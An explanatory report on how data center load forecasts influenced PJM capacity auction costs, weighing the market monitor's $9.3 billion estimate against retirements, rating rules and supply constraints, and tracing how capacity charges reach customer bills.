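About 83 percent of the monitor's $9.3 billion estimate for 2025/2026 comes from data center load that PJM was still forecasting in January 2024. The other 17 percent comes from load already in its historical data. By July 2025, data centers in PJM were using about as much power as that forecast had expected. The later auctions rely on forecasts of much larger increases, which PJM's published comparison with actual use doesn't cover yet.

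### How a data center gets into the forecast

A utility that expects a large new customer asks PJM to raise the forecast for its area. PJM calls this a large load adjustment. Under the timetable PJM presented in February 2026, it asks for the figures on July 1 and receives them by early September. The utilities then explain their requests to PJM's Load Analysis Subcommittee. In October or November, PJM shows the subcommittee which requests it has provisionally accepted, and it publishes the forecast in January.

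For the 2026 forecast, PJM (2026) marked projects with formal commitments as "firm" and let only those affect the capacity auction. It also checked how long each data center would take to reach full power. The 2024 forecast, which helped set the capacity price customers were paying in early 2026, came before PJM tightened its vetting.

The load PJM accepts directly affects how much capacity it tries to buy. *27/28 BRA Results* (Langbein, 2025) reports a forecast peak of 164,579 MW for 2027/2028, 5,250 MW higher than for the previous auction. By the monitor's figures, data center load grew by 5,078 MW between the two auctions, which accounts for about 97 percent of the increase.

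### Existing and forecast load, auction by auction

The monitor divides its dollar estimates between existing (embedded) and forecast (above-embedded) load. Forecast load includes growth at existing data centers as well as new ones, as the American Public Power Association notes, though news coverage often calls it "unbuilt" data centers. A data center that opened between the January 2024 forecast and the July 2024 auction would also count as forecast load.

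In billions of dollars, the split looks like this:

| Delivery year | Data center effect | From forecast load | From existing load | Forecast load's share of the effect | Forecast load's share of data center MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/2026 | $9.3 | $7.7 | $1.6 | 83% | 59% |
| 2026/2027 | $7.3 | About $7.3 | Close to zero | About 100% | 66% |
| 2027/2028 | $6.5 | $6.2 | $0.3 | 95% | 76% |
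| All three | $23.1 | $21.3 | $1.8 | 92% | n/a |

*Insufficient Data Center Load Forecasting Likely a Big Part of PJM's Problem*, a column by the energy consultant Kelly-Detwiler (2025), quotes the monitor's figure of $7.7 billion. The column prints the figure in thousands of dollars without labeling the unit, and gives the increase as 115 percent, although the dollar amounts imply about 111 percent. The $6.2 billion and $21.3 billion come from Utility Dive. The 2026/2027 row, about $7.4 billion, is the three-auction total minus the other two auctions. Allowing for rounding, it is the whole effect for that year.

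Forecast load made up 77 percent of data center megawatts for 2028/2029, but Monitoring Analytics didn't split the $6.3 billion between existing and forecast load in the results it presented in July 2026.

The 4,101 MW of existing data centers added almost nothing to the cost of the 2026/2027 auction because of the price floor. Removing the forecast data center load alone would probably have brought the price down to the floor, so removing the existing load as well could not have lowered it further.

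Monitoring Analytics' *Complaint of the Independent Market Monitor for PJM* (2025), filed with FERC, supports this explanation. It calculates that with neither the cap nor the floor, data centers would have added $14.2 billion to the cost of the 2026/2027 auction, which would have been $5.1 billion without them. With the floor, the cost without data centers would have been $8.9 billion. If only the cap is lifted, data centers add roughly $10.4 billion, well below the $14.2 billion.

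### The split depends on which load comes out first

The monitor calculated the figure for forecast load as the amount saved by removing that load while keeping existing data centers in. It attributed the rest of the total to existing load. Removing existing load first can produce a very different split.

In the earlier example of a region with four power plants, the price was $300 when demand was 98 MW, because the oil turbine was needed, and $100 when demand was 95 MW or less. Suppose the 98 MW includes 3 MW of existing data centers and 3 MW of forecast ones. Removing the forecast load first saves $19,900 a day, and then removing the existing load saves only $300 more. If the existing load is removed first, the $19,900 is attributed to it and the $300 to the forecast load, even though the two groups are the same size and have the same effect on the price.

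For 2025/2026, the order in which load is removed probably matters a lot. Removing only the 3,273 MW of existing data center load would have moved the demand curve by about 3,070 MW, which is most of the width of its steepest part. The cost attributed to existing data centers would then have been much higher than $1.6 billion.

The order in which existing and forecast data center load are removed matters far less for 2027/2028. Removing only the existing load would have lowered the requirement by about 3,750 MW, but PJM was 6,517 MW short, so the price would have stayed at the cap. Forecast load accounts for nearly all of the effect in either order.

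For the first quarter of 2026, the monitor's split works out to about $8.95 per megawatt-hour from forecast data center load and $1.84 from existing data center load, or 15 percent and 3 percent of the rise in the total cost of wholesale power. The combined 18 percent is more reliable than either share because it doesn't depend on the order in which the two loads are counted.

### Checking the 61 percent and the 4 percent

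The best-known version of the split comes from the Ohio Manufacturers' Association, an industry group that has long complained about utility forecasts. Its *Watchdog* (2026) reported in January that "speculative" data center forecasts had raised capacity prices by 61 percent in the latest auction, compared with 4 percent for existing and committed data centers.

The percentages are about right. The 2027/2028 auction cost $16.4 billion. Without the $6.2 billion from forecast load, it would have cost $10.2 billion, and $6.2 billion is 61 percent of that. The remaining $0.3 billion is about 3 percent of the $9.9 billion the auction would have cost with no data centers. The association may have got 4 percent by subtracting 61 from the 65.5 percent that Monitoring Analytics gives for all data centers. The two percentages have different bases, so subtracting one from the other isn't quite right,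 but the difference is only about one percentage point.

The wording is less reliable. The monitor measured the auction's cost, not its price, though the two move closely together here. The phrase "existing and committed" wrongly groups data centers that developers have committed to build but haven't opened with existing ones, when they belong in the forecast load. The association calls the whole forecast category "speculative", although it includes projects already under construction.

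The association's largest error is its headline claim that unbuilt data centers cost customers $47 billion over three years. The three auctions cost $47 billion in total, of which the monitor attributed $21.3 billion to forecast load.

### What had turned up by July 2025

In May 2026, PJM (2026) published a report comparing its forecasts with the power that data centers actually used. It took the large load adjustments for July 2025 from the forecast it had issued that January, and set them against the peaks that utilities later reported. The megawatts by zone were:

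| Zone | Forecast for July 2025 | Actual peak | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominion (Virginia, North Carolina) | 4,970 | 5,563 | +12% |
| American Electric Power (Ohio and nearby states) | 1,761 | 1,726 | −2% |
| Commonwealth Edison (northern Illinois) | 546 | 623 | +14% |
| Public Service Electric & Gas (New Jersey) | 289 | 255 | −12% |
| Four other zones | 169 | None shown | n/a |
| Total | 7,735 | 8,167 | +6% |

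Actual use was higher than forecast, almost entirely because of Dominion. That is the opposite of what critics of the forecasts would expect.

The comparison has weaknesses. The utilities that asked for the adjustments also supplied the figures for actual use. A six-month forecast is also a fairly easy test, because a data center due to open by July is usually well under construction in January.

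The forecast may have been a larger underestimate than it appears. In *Data Center Accuracy Report*, Boyd (2026) noted that the forecasts may include more than data centers. If so, the forecast for data centers alone was lower than 7,735 MW. PJM also has no historical data for nine of the 14 zones with adjustments, and it withheld the figure for Baltimore because it would have revealed a single customer's use. The 8,167 MW therefore excludes any data centers running in those zones.

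The January 2024 forecast, made a year before the one PJM tested, is the relevant one for the first quarter of 2026. It included 7,927 MW of data center load for 2025/2026, about 3 percent less than the utilities reported for July 2025. The comparison is rough because the monitor and PJM count data centers slightly differently, and PJM's historical data was less complete in 2024. In the New Jersey zone, for instance, PJM had no hourly data to separate existing data centers from other customers, so it had to estimate their load.

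Even so, most of the load PJM expected seems to have been in place by the start of the delivery year. The gap between expected and actual load would have to be very large for nonexistent data centers to have produced the capacity prices of early 2026.

The forecasts behind the later auctions can't yet be checked against actual load. To match the forecast for the 2027/2028 auction, data center load has to more than double from its July 2025 level within two years. Much of the longer-term growth is forecast for places with little or no track record. Dominion accounted for 68 percent of the load in July 2025, but PJM expects its share to fall to 36 percent by 2030. PJM plans to repeat the comparison every May, so the next one should test the forecast for summer 2026.

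PJM has already lowered that forecast once. Lower projections for large loads reduced the expected summer 2026 peak by 0.7 percent when PJM updated the forecast in January, according to the American Public Power Association, which attributes part of the lower forecast to better vetting. That reduction is roughly 1,100 MW, or 9 percent of the data center load in the forecast PJM had used for the 2026/2027 auction.

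### Why requests can exceed real demand

A developer looking for 300 MW may apply in Virginia, Ohio and Pennsylvania and build wherever it can get power first. If each utility passes the request on, PJM receives requests for 900 MW for one 300 MW data center. Kelly-Detwiler says duplicate requests are common among both data center companies and speculators who hope to sell a site once it has a place in line. He cites a former Google senior director's estimate that there could be five to ten times as many requests as data centers built.

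Power plant developers used to do much the same. Of the plants that applied to connect to US grids between 2000 and 2018, only 19 percent were supplying power by the end of 2023, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures in the same column. This is a reason to be cautious about applications, but it doesn't measure the error in PJM's forecast, because a data center project has to get past both its utility and PJM before it is included.

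How much those checks remove is disputed. Kelly-Detwiler found that PJM made only minimal cuts to the utilities' numbers for its 2025 forecast. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which represents the state's residential utility customers, objected that utilities use widely varying standards to decide which projects to include. It told PJM in October that the combined requests "massively overshoot" recent national forecasts of data center growth. By then PJM staff had proposed that utilities ask developers about duplicate projects, Utility Dive reported.

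The forecast can also overstate how much power a real project will use in a given year. Data centers fill up gradually as their owners install equipment. One that adds 60 MW a year takes five years to reach 300 MW, so a forecast of 300 MW for its first summer would be 240 MW too high. Some never use as much power as they requested, because developers can ask for enough to run every server at full power, plus room to expand. Others may generate some of their own power.

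In July 2026, Utility Dive cited a report from the credit rating agency Morningstar DBRS that described growing local opposition to data centers and the loss of some major projects. If a project is canceled after the auction, the clearing price doesn't change.

### The Charles River Associates forecast

PJM's forecast starts with requests from utilities and removes what looks doubtful. The consulting firm Charles River Associates has been preparing an independent one for PJM that begins with national demand for computing. Stover and Patria (2026), who lead the project, explained the method in slides for an August *LAS Meeting* of PJM's load subcommittee:

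1. **Estimate national demand.** The consultants project AI training, the everyday use of AI models, and all other computing separately. Before any limits on supply, the total grows by about 17 percent a year until 2032 and 3 percent a year after that.
2. **Apply limits.** Shortages of power, chips or materials can hold growth below that path. Whichever is tightest in a given year sets the ceiling.
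3. **Give PJM a share.** PJM starts with 35 percent, based on data centers already running or under construction.
4. **Score individual projects.** The consultants look for duplicates and judge how ready each site and developer is.
5. **Reconcile the two.** The national estimate determines the total, and the project list determines where and when it appears. Projects that don't fit can be delayed, moved, powered on site or dropped.

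Duplicate requests can't inflate the total under this method, as they can when PJM adds up what utilities submit. But the result depends heavily on guesses about AI. The consultants assume that AI use will spread much as internet use did, but faster, and that demand for training will shrink after 2032 as developers run out of public data. They also assume that some of the demand held back by shortages is lost for good, which tends to lower the forecast.

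The August figures were preliminary, with final results due on October 14, so it is too early to compare megawatts directly. Data center load in PJM's forecasts rises by 26 percent between the 2027/2028 and 2028/2029 auctions, compared with 17 percent a year in the consultants' national estimate before any limits. This is weak evidence that PJM's numbers are too high, because PJM's figure is for peak load in a single region, while the consultants' is for national capacity and is averaged over several years.

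### Paying for load that doesn't appear

If a forecast data center never opens, customers still pay the price it helped to set. In the four-plant example, capacity cost $29,400 a day with 5 MW of data centers in the forecast. If those data centers open, they pay $1,500 of that and other customers pay $27,900. If they don't, other customers pay all of it.

The monitor's estimate is $20,100 in both cases. It includes both the cost of serving data centers and the cost of expecting them, and the two can't be separated in the figure. Monitoring Analytics has objected to this feature of the market, writing that the "extreme uncertainty" of the forecasts raises questions about what it means to clear an auction based on them.

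P3's *Incremental Auctions* (2026), a leaflet from a group of power plant owners, points out that PJM can correct part of a mistake in its smaller follow-up auctions, where it can adjust the reliability requirement. If PJM bought 1,000 MW too much at $300 per megawatt and sold it back at $50, customers would recover $50 for each surplus megawatt but still pay $300 for each one they kept. The monitor wants PJM to stop selling back capacity from the main auction, or to do so only at the main auction's price.

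### The case for buying ahead

PJM has to buy capacity for data centers before they open, because a new power plant usually takes years to build. The Altoona Mirror's *Power load growth forecast drops slightly* (2026) describes how a forecast that is too low can strain reliability and one that is too high can raise bills.

The 2025/2026 delivery year is an example of the first risk. If PJM had counted only the 3,273 MW of data center load in its historical data, it would have planned for about 4,900 MW less than data centers used in July 2025. That shortfall, about 3 percent of the forecast peak, would have come out of the reserve. The reserve margin includes some allowance for errors in the demand forecast, according to the American Public Power Association, but it also has to cover plant breakdowns and extreme weather.

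PJM secured a reserve margin of 14.4 percent in its capacity auction for 2027/2028, below its target of 20 percent. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes the gap to the surge in data center load and to supply chain delays. If even half of the forecast data centers open on time, PJM will need most of the capacity it bought.

The argument is weaker where a higher price can't bring in more supply. The 2025/2026 auction came too late for anyone to respond by building a large plant, though owners could still keep old ones open. In the later auctions, the cap kept the price from rising further. Lahvis and colleagues add that uncertainty about data center growth discourages investors, who could be left with a new plant and too few customers if the forecast is wrong.

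## Is it right to call data centers the cause?

Data centers were a cause of the high capacity price for 2025/2026, and probably the largest one. But PJM also lost several thousand megawatts of power plants, raised its reserve margin and left some available supply out of the auction. The monitor's estimates for some of these other causes overlap with its $9.3 billion estimate for data centers, so the estimates can't be treated as separate shares of one total.

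### The monitor's argument

The monitor made its case in June 2025, in Part G of its analysis of the auction. As the American Public Power Association summarizes it, the argument has three steps:

1. Without data center growth, supply would not have been tight in the 2025/2026 auction, and prices would not have been high.
2. Other demand, which the monitor calls "organic" load, was growing slowly.
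3. Data center growth is therefore the primary reason for the high price.

The evidence for the first step is the monitor's rerun of the auction. In slides from the same month, Monitoring Analytics wrote that, "holding aside all other issues", data center load "by itself" had raised the auction's cost by 174.3 percent. "By itself" is a little misleading, because the monitor kept the other issues in place when it reran the auction. It therefore measured what data centers added to a market that retirements and rule changes had already tightened.

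### Would supply have been tight without data centers?

Probably not. PJM bought 660 MW more than its requirement for 2025/2026, compared with 7,754 MW more for the year before, as Horger and Keech (2024) of PJM reported in *2025/2026 Base Residual Auction Results*. Removing data centers lowers the requirement by about 7,400 MW, which would have made the surplus roughly as large as it had been a year earlier. (The comparison is approximate because PJM changed how it counts a megawatt of capacity between the two auctions.)

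The monitor's result implies that the price would still have risen without data centers, to an average of about $110 per MW-day, nearly four times the previous year's $28.92. Some of that increase probably comes from higher offers. *Drivers of PJM's Capacity Market Price Surge* (Shenstone-Harris, Mattioda and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a plant that needs $400 a day to stay open. Its owner can offer at $50 per MW-day if PJM credits the plant with 8 MW of capacity, but has to ask for $80 if PJM cuts the credit to 5 MW.

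The first step of the argument holds for this auction, but data centers aren't the only factor that passes the test. Horger and Keech did a similar calculation for plants that had retired or that PJM had excused from offering, usually because their owners planned to close them. They estimated that with those plants back in the auction, the price would have been around $100 per MW-day. Assuming a single price for the whole grid, that would have cut the auction's cost by roughly $8 billion. This estimate is cruder than the monitor's $9.3 billion, but the two are close enough that "but for plant retirements" would be about as accurate as the monitor's wording.

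### Was other demand growing slowly?

PJM's peak load forecast rose by 3,243 MW, or about 2 percent, between the 2024/2025 and 2025/2026 auctions. Horger and Keech attributed the increase to data centers, industrial growth and electrification, but did not say how much each contributed.

The monitor's figures suggest that data centers accounted for most of the growth in forecast demand. The 2025/2026 forecast included 4,654 MW of data center load beyond what was already in the historical data. Without that load, the forecast would have been about 149,200 MW, lower than the 150,640 MW PJM had used for the previous auction. The earlier forecast also included some data center growth, so this doesn't prove that other demand was flat, but it would be hard to argue that it was surging.

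The monitor's calculation removes all 7,927 MW of data center load, including data centers that were already running when capacity cost $28.92. It therefore estimates what the auction would have cost if PJM had no data centers. Explaining why the price jumped requires looking at what changed since the last auction, and the whole load forecast, including data centers, had grown by less than half of 7,927 MW.

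### What changed between the two auctions

Horger and Keech tracked the change in surplus, meaning the capacity that sellers offered minus the amount PJM required:

| Change since the 2024/2025 auction | Effect on the surplus |
|---|---|
| Surplus for 2024/2025 | 16,040 MW |
| Plants that retired or that PJM excused from offering | −5,696 MW |
| Higher reserve margin | −4,262 MW |
| Higher load forecast | −3,532 MW |
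| New rules for modeling risk and rating plants | −2,682 MW |
| Other changes in supply | +646 MW |
| Surplus for 2025/2026 | 514 MW |

The higher load forecast accounts for 23 percent of the lost surplus. Data centers' share could have been higher if other demand was shrinking, or lower if factories and electric heating made up much of the growth.

The reserve margin is harder to classify. It rose about three percentage points, and Horger and Keech attribute roughly two-thirds of the increase to greater uncertainty about load in extreme conditions. That is a demand-side cause, but they don't connect it with data centers.

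PJM's figures give a very different impression from the monitor's, which attribute 63.5 percent of the auction's cost to data centers, but the two are compatible because they measure different things. PJM counts the megawatts lost since the previous auction, while the monitor calculates the dollar effect of removing all data center load, old and new. PJM's count also has a drawback, because it treats every lost megawatt alike even though the last few thousand caused nearly all of the price increase.

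PJM and the monitor both had a stake in the answer. PJM published this breakdown in August 2024, while it was defending rules it had just introduced, and the monitor was about to argue that those rules had cost customers billions.

### The monitor's estimates for other causes

The monitor published Part A of its analysis in September 2024, nine months before the data center estimate. Bowring (2024) attached it to *Testimony of Joseph E. Bowring*, a statement for a Pennsylvania House committee. Part A uses the same method as Part G, making one change at a time.

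| Cause | What the monitor changed | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| New plant ratings | Returned to PJM's previous method | $4.4 billion |
| Plants kept open but not counted | Added two Baltimore-area plants to supply | $4.3 billion |
| Exempt plants that did not offer | Added them to supply | $4.1 billion |
| Summer ratings for gas plants | Credited the plants with their winter output | $2.7 to $8.0 billion |
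| Limits on moving capacity between zones | Cleared PJM as a single zone | $1.2 billion |
| Data centers (Part G) | Removed them from the load forecast | $9.3 billion |

In its October response, PJM (2024) accepted the simulations, saying the results were in the direction it would expect, but objected to almost everything the monitor concluded from them.

PJM used to credit a gas or coal plant according to how often it broke down. Since the 2025/2026 auction, it has based the credit on expected output in the riskiest hours, many of which are now in winter. The credit for a simple gas turbine fell from 90 to 62 percent of its full output, and the credit for a solar farm with sun-tracking panels fell from 50 to 14 percent, according to Shenstone-Harris and colleagues.

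PJM also reduced the amount of capacity it required, which offset most of these cuts. Horger and Keech estimated that the new rules removed about 28,100 MW of supply and 25,400 MW of demand, leaving the net loss of 2,682 MW in their breakdown. PJM added that nearly all of the effect came from its new modeling of winter risk, which it understood the monitor to support, rather than the rating formula the monitor blamed.

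The owner of Brandon Shores and Wagner, two power stations in the Baltimore zone, planned to close them by June 2025, but PJM arranged for them to keep running until new transmission lines are ready. PJM counted on the plants when it studied how much capacity the Baltimore area would need from outside, but left them out of the auction's supply. Customers therefore paid to keep the plants open and also paid a capacity price that PJM had set as though they were closed.

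PJM answered that the plants' contracts required them to run only in limited circumstances. It also noted that the monitor had until recently wanted such plants kept out, arguing that including them holds down the price that new plants need. PJM has a fair point about consistency, but it then changed its own position too and counted both stations from the next auction on.

Wind, solar, hydro and storage owners did not have to offer their capacity for 2025/2026, and some didn't. The monitor called this withholding and an exercise of market power. PJM agreed that some capacity had not been offered, but said the monitor had shown no evidence of the owners' motive. An owner with a single wind farm gains nothing by pushing up a price it won't receive, and may have wanted to avoid the penalties for failing to deliver. The owners' motive matters for whether they misbehaved, but it doesn't affect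 the $4.1 billion.

Gas plants can produce more in cold weather, but PJM capped their credit at their summer capability. The monitor estimated that using winter ratings would raise the credit by 8.8 percent on average. The range in the table is wide because the result depends on how far the reserve margin would fall in response. PJM doubted that it would fall at all, since moving risk from winter to summer could raise it instead. PJM also noted that nobody had checked whether the transmission lines could carry the extra power.

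PJM's broadest complaint was that the monitor had left out tests with inconvenient results. In October 2023 the monitor had listed "core flaws" in the capacity market, including that PJM lets customers sell reductions in their electricity use and lets plants outside the region sell capacity. PJM calculated that without those two kinds of supply, and under its old rating rules, the 2025/2026 auction would have cost $20.8 billion instead of $14.7 billion. The calculation shows how much a list of causes depends on which changes someone tests, though it doesn't rebut any particular estimate.

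The later parts of the series concentrate on demand. Parts C and D vary the demand curve and raise the load forecast by 2.5 or 5 percent, as Monitoring Analytics told PJM's members in December 2024, and Part F adds price caps. Part F doesn't specify what kind of customer the extra 5 percent comes from, because the auction responds to megawatts, whoever uses them. If the monitor had removed 7,927 MW of households from the forecast instead of data centers, it would have got much the same $9.3 billion, apart from the effect of location. The reason for singling out data centers is the second step of the argument, that theirs was the load that was growing.

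### The Synapse report

Shenstone-Harris and colleagues at Synapse Energy Economics, a consulting firm, wrote their April 2025 report for the District of Columbia's Office of the People's Counsel, which represents electricity customers there. They call the price increase a "perfect storm" with four causes: the new plant ratings, plant retirements together with the two uncounted Baltimore-area stations, the backlog of new plants waiting to connect to the grid, and rising demand from data centers and electrification.

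They take their dollar figures for the ratings and the Baltimore-area stations from the monitor's Part A, so they don't confirm those estimates independently. They give no dollar figure for demand, since the monitor had not yet published one, and they don't rank the four causes. Their client had joined a complaint asking federal regulators to count plants like Brandon Shores and to end the exemptions from offering, so it had a reason to draw attention to PJM's rules.

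Still, data centers play a strikingly small part in the report. In April 2025, a careful reader of the evidence on this auction could list them as half of the fourth item, but two months later the monitor was calling them the primary reason.

### Why the causes add up to more than 100 percent

The monitor's estimates add up to $24.9 billion, or 170 percent of the $14.7 billion that PJM paid in the auction, so they cannot be separate shares of its cost. That total uses the lowest figure for winter output and leaves out the limits between zones.

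The four-plant example from earlier shows how this happens. The region needed 98 MW, including 5 MW for data centers, and had to buy from an oil turbine at $300 per megawatt. Suppose the region also used to have a 5 MW hydro plant that offered its capacity for nothing, and that it closed just before the auction. The daily cost of capacity in each case would be:

| | Hydro plant open | Hydro plant closed |
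|---|---|---|
| **No data centers (93 MW needed)** | $9,300 | $9,300 |
| **With data centers (98 MW needed)** | $9,800 | $29,400 |

The actual cost is $29,400. Without the data centers, it would have been $9,300, so they added $20,100. If the hydro plant had stayed open, the cost would have been $9,800, so the closure added $19,600. Both statements are true, but the two amounts add up to $39,700, which is more than the total cost.

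The region only needs the oil turbine if both things happen, so preventing either one saves nearly all the money. The two savings can't be added together because the region can only stop needing the turbine once. Subtracting would also be wrong, because even if data centers added $20,100 of the total, the closure could have added more than the remaining $9,300.

Economists can calculate shares that do add up by averaging the amount each cause adds over every possible order of the causes. Each share is called a Shapley value. If the data centers arrive while the hydro plant is still open, they add $500. If they arrive after it closes, they add $20,100. Their share is the average, $10,300, and the closure's share, calculated the same way, is $9,800. This is a reasonable convention for splitting a bill, but it doesn't show which one "really" caused the increase.

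The monitor ran into the same overlap and measured it. Monitoring Analytics' *Analysis of the 2025/2026 RPM Base Residual Auction Part B* (2024) combines several of the changes from Part A:

| Changes made together | Sum of the separate effects | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt supply and kept-open plants | $8.4 billion | $5.1 billion |
| Kept-open plants and winter output | $7.0 billion | $6.4 billion |
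| All three | $11.1 billion | $7.6 billion |

(The winter figures here assume an unchanged reserve margin.)

The first megawatts of added supply or reduced demand save the most, because the demand curve is so steep just above the requirement. Further megawatts save less because the price has already fallen. Counting the two Baltimore-area stations would have raised the amount PJM bought by only about 1,440 MW and saved $4.3 billion, or nearly $3 million per megawatt, compared with about $1.2 million per megawatt from removing data centers.

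The $9.3 billion therefore depends partly on PJM's other choices. With all three changes in Part B, the auction would have cost $7.1 billion, data centers included. Data centers could then have added at most $7.1 billion, because the cost without them can't be less than zero. Similarly, the auction would have cost $5.4 billion without data centers, so the three changes could then have saved at most $5.4 billion instead of $7.6 billion.

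The effect of a rule change on costs can depend heavily on how much spare capacity there is. In August 2023, PJM tested an early version of its new risk and rating rules by simulating the 2024/2025 auction, when there was plenty of spare capacity. Horger and Keech report that the simulated price rose from $43.33 to $52.48 per MW-day. Customers would have paid a little under $0.2 billion more, allowing for the fewer megawatts PJM would have bought under the new rules. The monitor estimates that the version PJM adopted added $4.4 billion a year later, when there was almost no spare capacity.

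The same caution applies to the first quarter of 2026. Data centers added about $10.79 per megawatt-hour to capacity costs, or 18 percent of the rise in the total cost of wholesale power. Converted in the same way, the three changes in Part B come to about $8.82, or 15 percent. The two amounts total $19.61, which is more than the $14.21 rise in capacity costs. The 18 percent is a fair estimate of how much smaller the rise in total cost would have been without data centers' effect on the capacity price. It does not measure how much smaller the rise would have been if PJM had counted Brandon Shores.

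### Is "primary" the right word?

The third step of the monitor's argument doesn't follow from the first two. A cause can be necessary for a high price without being the main cause, and several causes here were necessary or nearly so.

A better argument for calling data centers the "primary" cause compares how far each change would have lowered the cost. Removing data centers lowers it to $5.4 billion, while making all three Part B changes at once lowers it to $7.1 billion. By this measure, data centers had a larger effect than the three rules combined, though not by a wide margin, and the order might be reversed under the monitor's most generous assumption about winter output. If PJM's rough estimate is right, plant retirements had about as large an effect as data centers.

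The monitor itself used to rank the causes differently. In August 2024, weeks after the auction, it wrote that the extreme prices "were not primarily a result of the fundamentals" of supply and demand, and pointed to the new ratings and the exempt supply. The passage is in the material Bowring gave to the Pennsylvania committee. Data center load is one of those fundamentals, so this is hard to reconcile with the monitor's statement ten months later that data centers were the primary reason for the same prices. The monitor hadn't yet calculated the effect of data centers when it made the earlier claim, which may fully explain the change. But the causes also overlap, so the monitor could cite a large figure for the effect of the rules in 2024 and another for the effect of data centers in 2025.

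Later events support the monitor's second answer. For the 2026/2027 auction, PJM counted the two Baltimore-area stations as supply and ended the exemption for wind, solar and storage. Shenstone-Harris and colleagues had expected the two changes to add about 3,600 MW of supply. If PJM's rules had been the main problem, the changes should have eased prices somewhat, but the price rose to the cap as forecast data center load grew by another 4,000 MW.

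PJM had also lowered its rating for the most common type of gas plant from 80 to 74 percent, and the total supply on offer was slightly smaller than the year before, so the effect of data centers is hard to isolate. But data centers seem to explain why capacity has stayed expensive better than they explain the original jump, which is what customers were paying for in early 2026.

### "Just supply and demand"

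PJM's spokesperson responded in May 2026 that prices are high because supply is tight and demand is growing, and that the markets are working.

The monitor had already rejected this kind of answer in Part G. It said that describing the results as simply a reflection of supply and demand was "misleading", because the growth came from data centers, was unprecedented and uncertain, and so needed "a different approach". A year later, Bowring was still complaining to Utility Dive that PJM was acting as if it were "business as usual".

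Taken literally, PJM is right to attribute the price rise to supply and demand, because data centers are customers and their demand for more power pushes the price up. Nothing in the monitor's argument disproves this. Data centers' unprecedented growth is still growth in demand, though it is surprising and perhaps unfair to everyone else.

The monitor has a stronger point that customers paid for a shortage with little prospect that their payments would end it. High prices normally bring in new supply, which brings prices back down. PJM estimated that a new gas turbine would need about $229 per MW-day from the capacity market to be worth building, and the 2025/2026 auction paid $269.92. But it paid that price for only one year, which doesn't help a developer who needs several years to build.

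PJM has largely conceded this. About a week before its spokesperson's statement, it published a report concluding that its present capacity market can't secure enough supply, now or in the future, because a one-year price isn't enough to get anyone to build. Lahvis and colleagues quote that conclusion and mostly agree with it. The two positions are only just compatible, because the price can measure a shortage correctly and still do little to fix it.

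PJM and the monitor disagree mostly about whether the market's rules should treat data centers like any other new demand, a question that rerunning the auction cannot settle.

### Why supply didn't respond

In their August 2026 report for New Jersey's utility regulator, Lahvis and colleagues call data centers "the primary driver" of the current risk that PJM will run short of capacity. The market monitor, a separate organization, reached the same conclusion, but the report's finding is more about the risk of shortages now and in the coming years than about the price PJM set in July 2024.

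They give nearly equal weight to supply. High prices over several auctions have not produced enough new plants, and they attribute this to obstacles that higher prices can't easily remove: getting permits, finding sites, and a worldwide equipment shortage that has made gas plants much more expensive. Investors also don't know how much data centers will grow or what PJM's rules will be by the time a plant is ready.

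The projects waiting to connect to the grid will add much less capacity than their combined size suggests. In mid-2024 they included about 105,000 MW of renewables, from which the monitor expected only about 2,400 MW of capacity after allowing for cancellations and for PJM's low ratings of wind and solar. Another 6,900 MW of efficient gas plants would yield about 2,800 MW. According to Bowring's testimony, between 24,000 and 58,000 MW of existing plants were also at risk of retirement by 2030.

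The effect of data centers on prices depends on these obstacles. If developers could build plants quickly, 7,927 MW of new demand would lead to a construction boom, and the capacity price would settle near the cost of a new plant. Instead, the price spiked because supply couldn't keep up. A state official who wants lower prices could try to slow demand growth or speed up new supply, and the $9.3 billion figure doesn't show which would be easier.

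### The Berkeley finding on retail prices

Marshall, citing Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, reports that nationally, more data centers have not always been linked to higher power prices. That finding concerns what customers across the country have paid in the past, while the monitor examined one auction in one region. The national finding therefore does not test the monitor's conclusion, though some people take it as evidence against the monitor.

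New load can lower everyone's retail rates as long as the grid has room for it. Retail prices include the cost of poles, wires and substations, much of which stays the same however much electricity people use. If a utility spends $1,000 on its network and sells 100 megawatt-hours, the network adds $10 to the price of each megawatt-hour. If a data center raises sales to 125 megawatt-hours and the network can handle it, that amount falls to $8.

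Sellers in PJM's 2024/2025 capacity auction offered more than 16,000 MW of surplus capacity. In the auction for the following year, PJM bought almost everything offered. With so little capacity left over, another customer raises the price for all the others instead of helping to share a fixed cost.

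## Who pays, and what has been done in response?

Households and businesses pay most of the capacity costs that the monitor attributes to data centers, because suppliers pass PJM's charges on to them, often after a delay. In early December 2026, PJM was still counting new data centers in its main capacity auction. FERC had extended the price cap and rejected most of PJM's plan for cutting off new data centers during shortages. FERC had also suspended PJM's plan to buy extra power plants. PJM now hopes to start that plan in March 2027.

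### How a capacity charge reaches a bill

PJM charges the companies that supply electricity, and they recover the money from their customers. In New Jersey, as Lahvis and colleagues explain, customers can choose a competing supplier or take default service from their utility, but they pay for capacity either way.

When a business starts paying the new capacity price depends on its contract. If its supplier passes capacity costs through, it pays the new price from June, when the delivery year starts, but a business with a fixed price may see no change until its contract ends.

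Default service can spread a price increase over several years. Suppose a utility replaces a third of its supply contracts each year, and the capacity cost built into new contracts jumps from $5 to $20 per megawatt-hour. Its customers would pay an average of $10 for capacity in the first year, $15 in the second and $20 in the third. A price decrease would take just as long to reach them in full.

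A household that uses 0.9 megawatt-hours a month would have paid about $13 a month more in early 2026 than a year earlier if its supplier had passed on the average rise in capacity costs immediately and in full. Nearly $10 of that would be due to data centers.

Real bills are harder to break down. Lahvis and colleagues attribute New Jersey's recent price shocks partly to the capacity market, but the 17 to 20 percent rise they cite in average bills in 2025 covers every kind of cost. That figure comes from the state's announcement of its February 2025 supply auction, held about seven months after PJM's capacity price jumped. Staggered contracts evidently didn't prevent a sharp increase.

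### Why an auction total is not the final cost

Some utilities own power plants, so they both buy and sell capacity. Suppose a utility needs 1,000 MW for its customers and owns plants that count for 900 MW. At $269.92 per MW-day, PJM charges it $269,920 a day and pays it $242,928, which leaves a net cost of $26,992. If state regulators credit the plants' income to the utility's customers, those customers are exposed to the auction price on only a tenth of the capacity they need.

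A long-term contract at a fixed price protects customers in a similar way. The monitor's $9.3 billion estimate for 2025/2026 is an increase in auction costs, so customers' bills probably rose by less.

### What "not reversible" means

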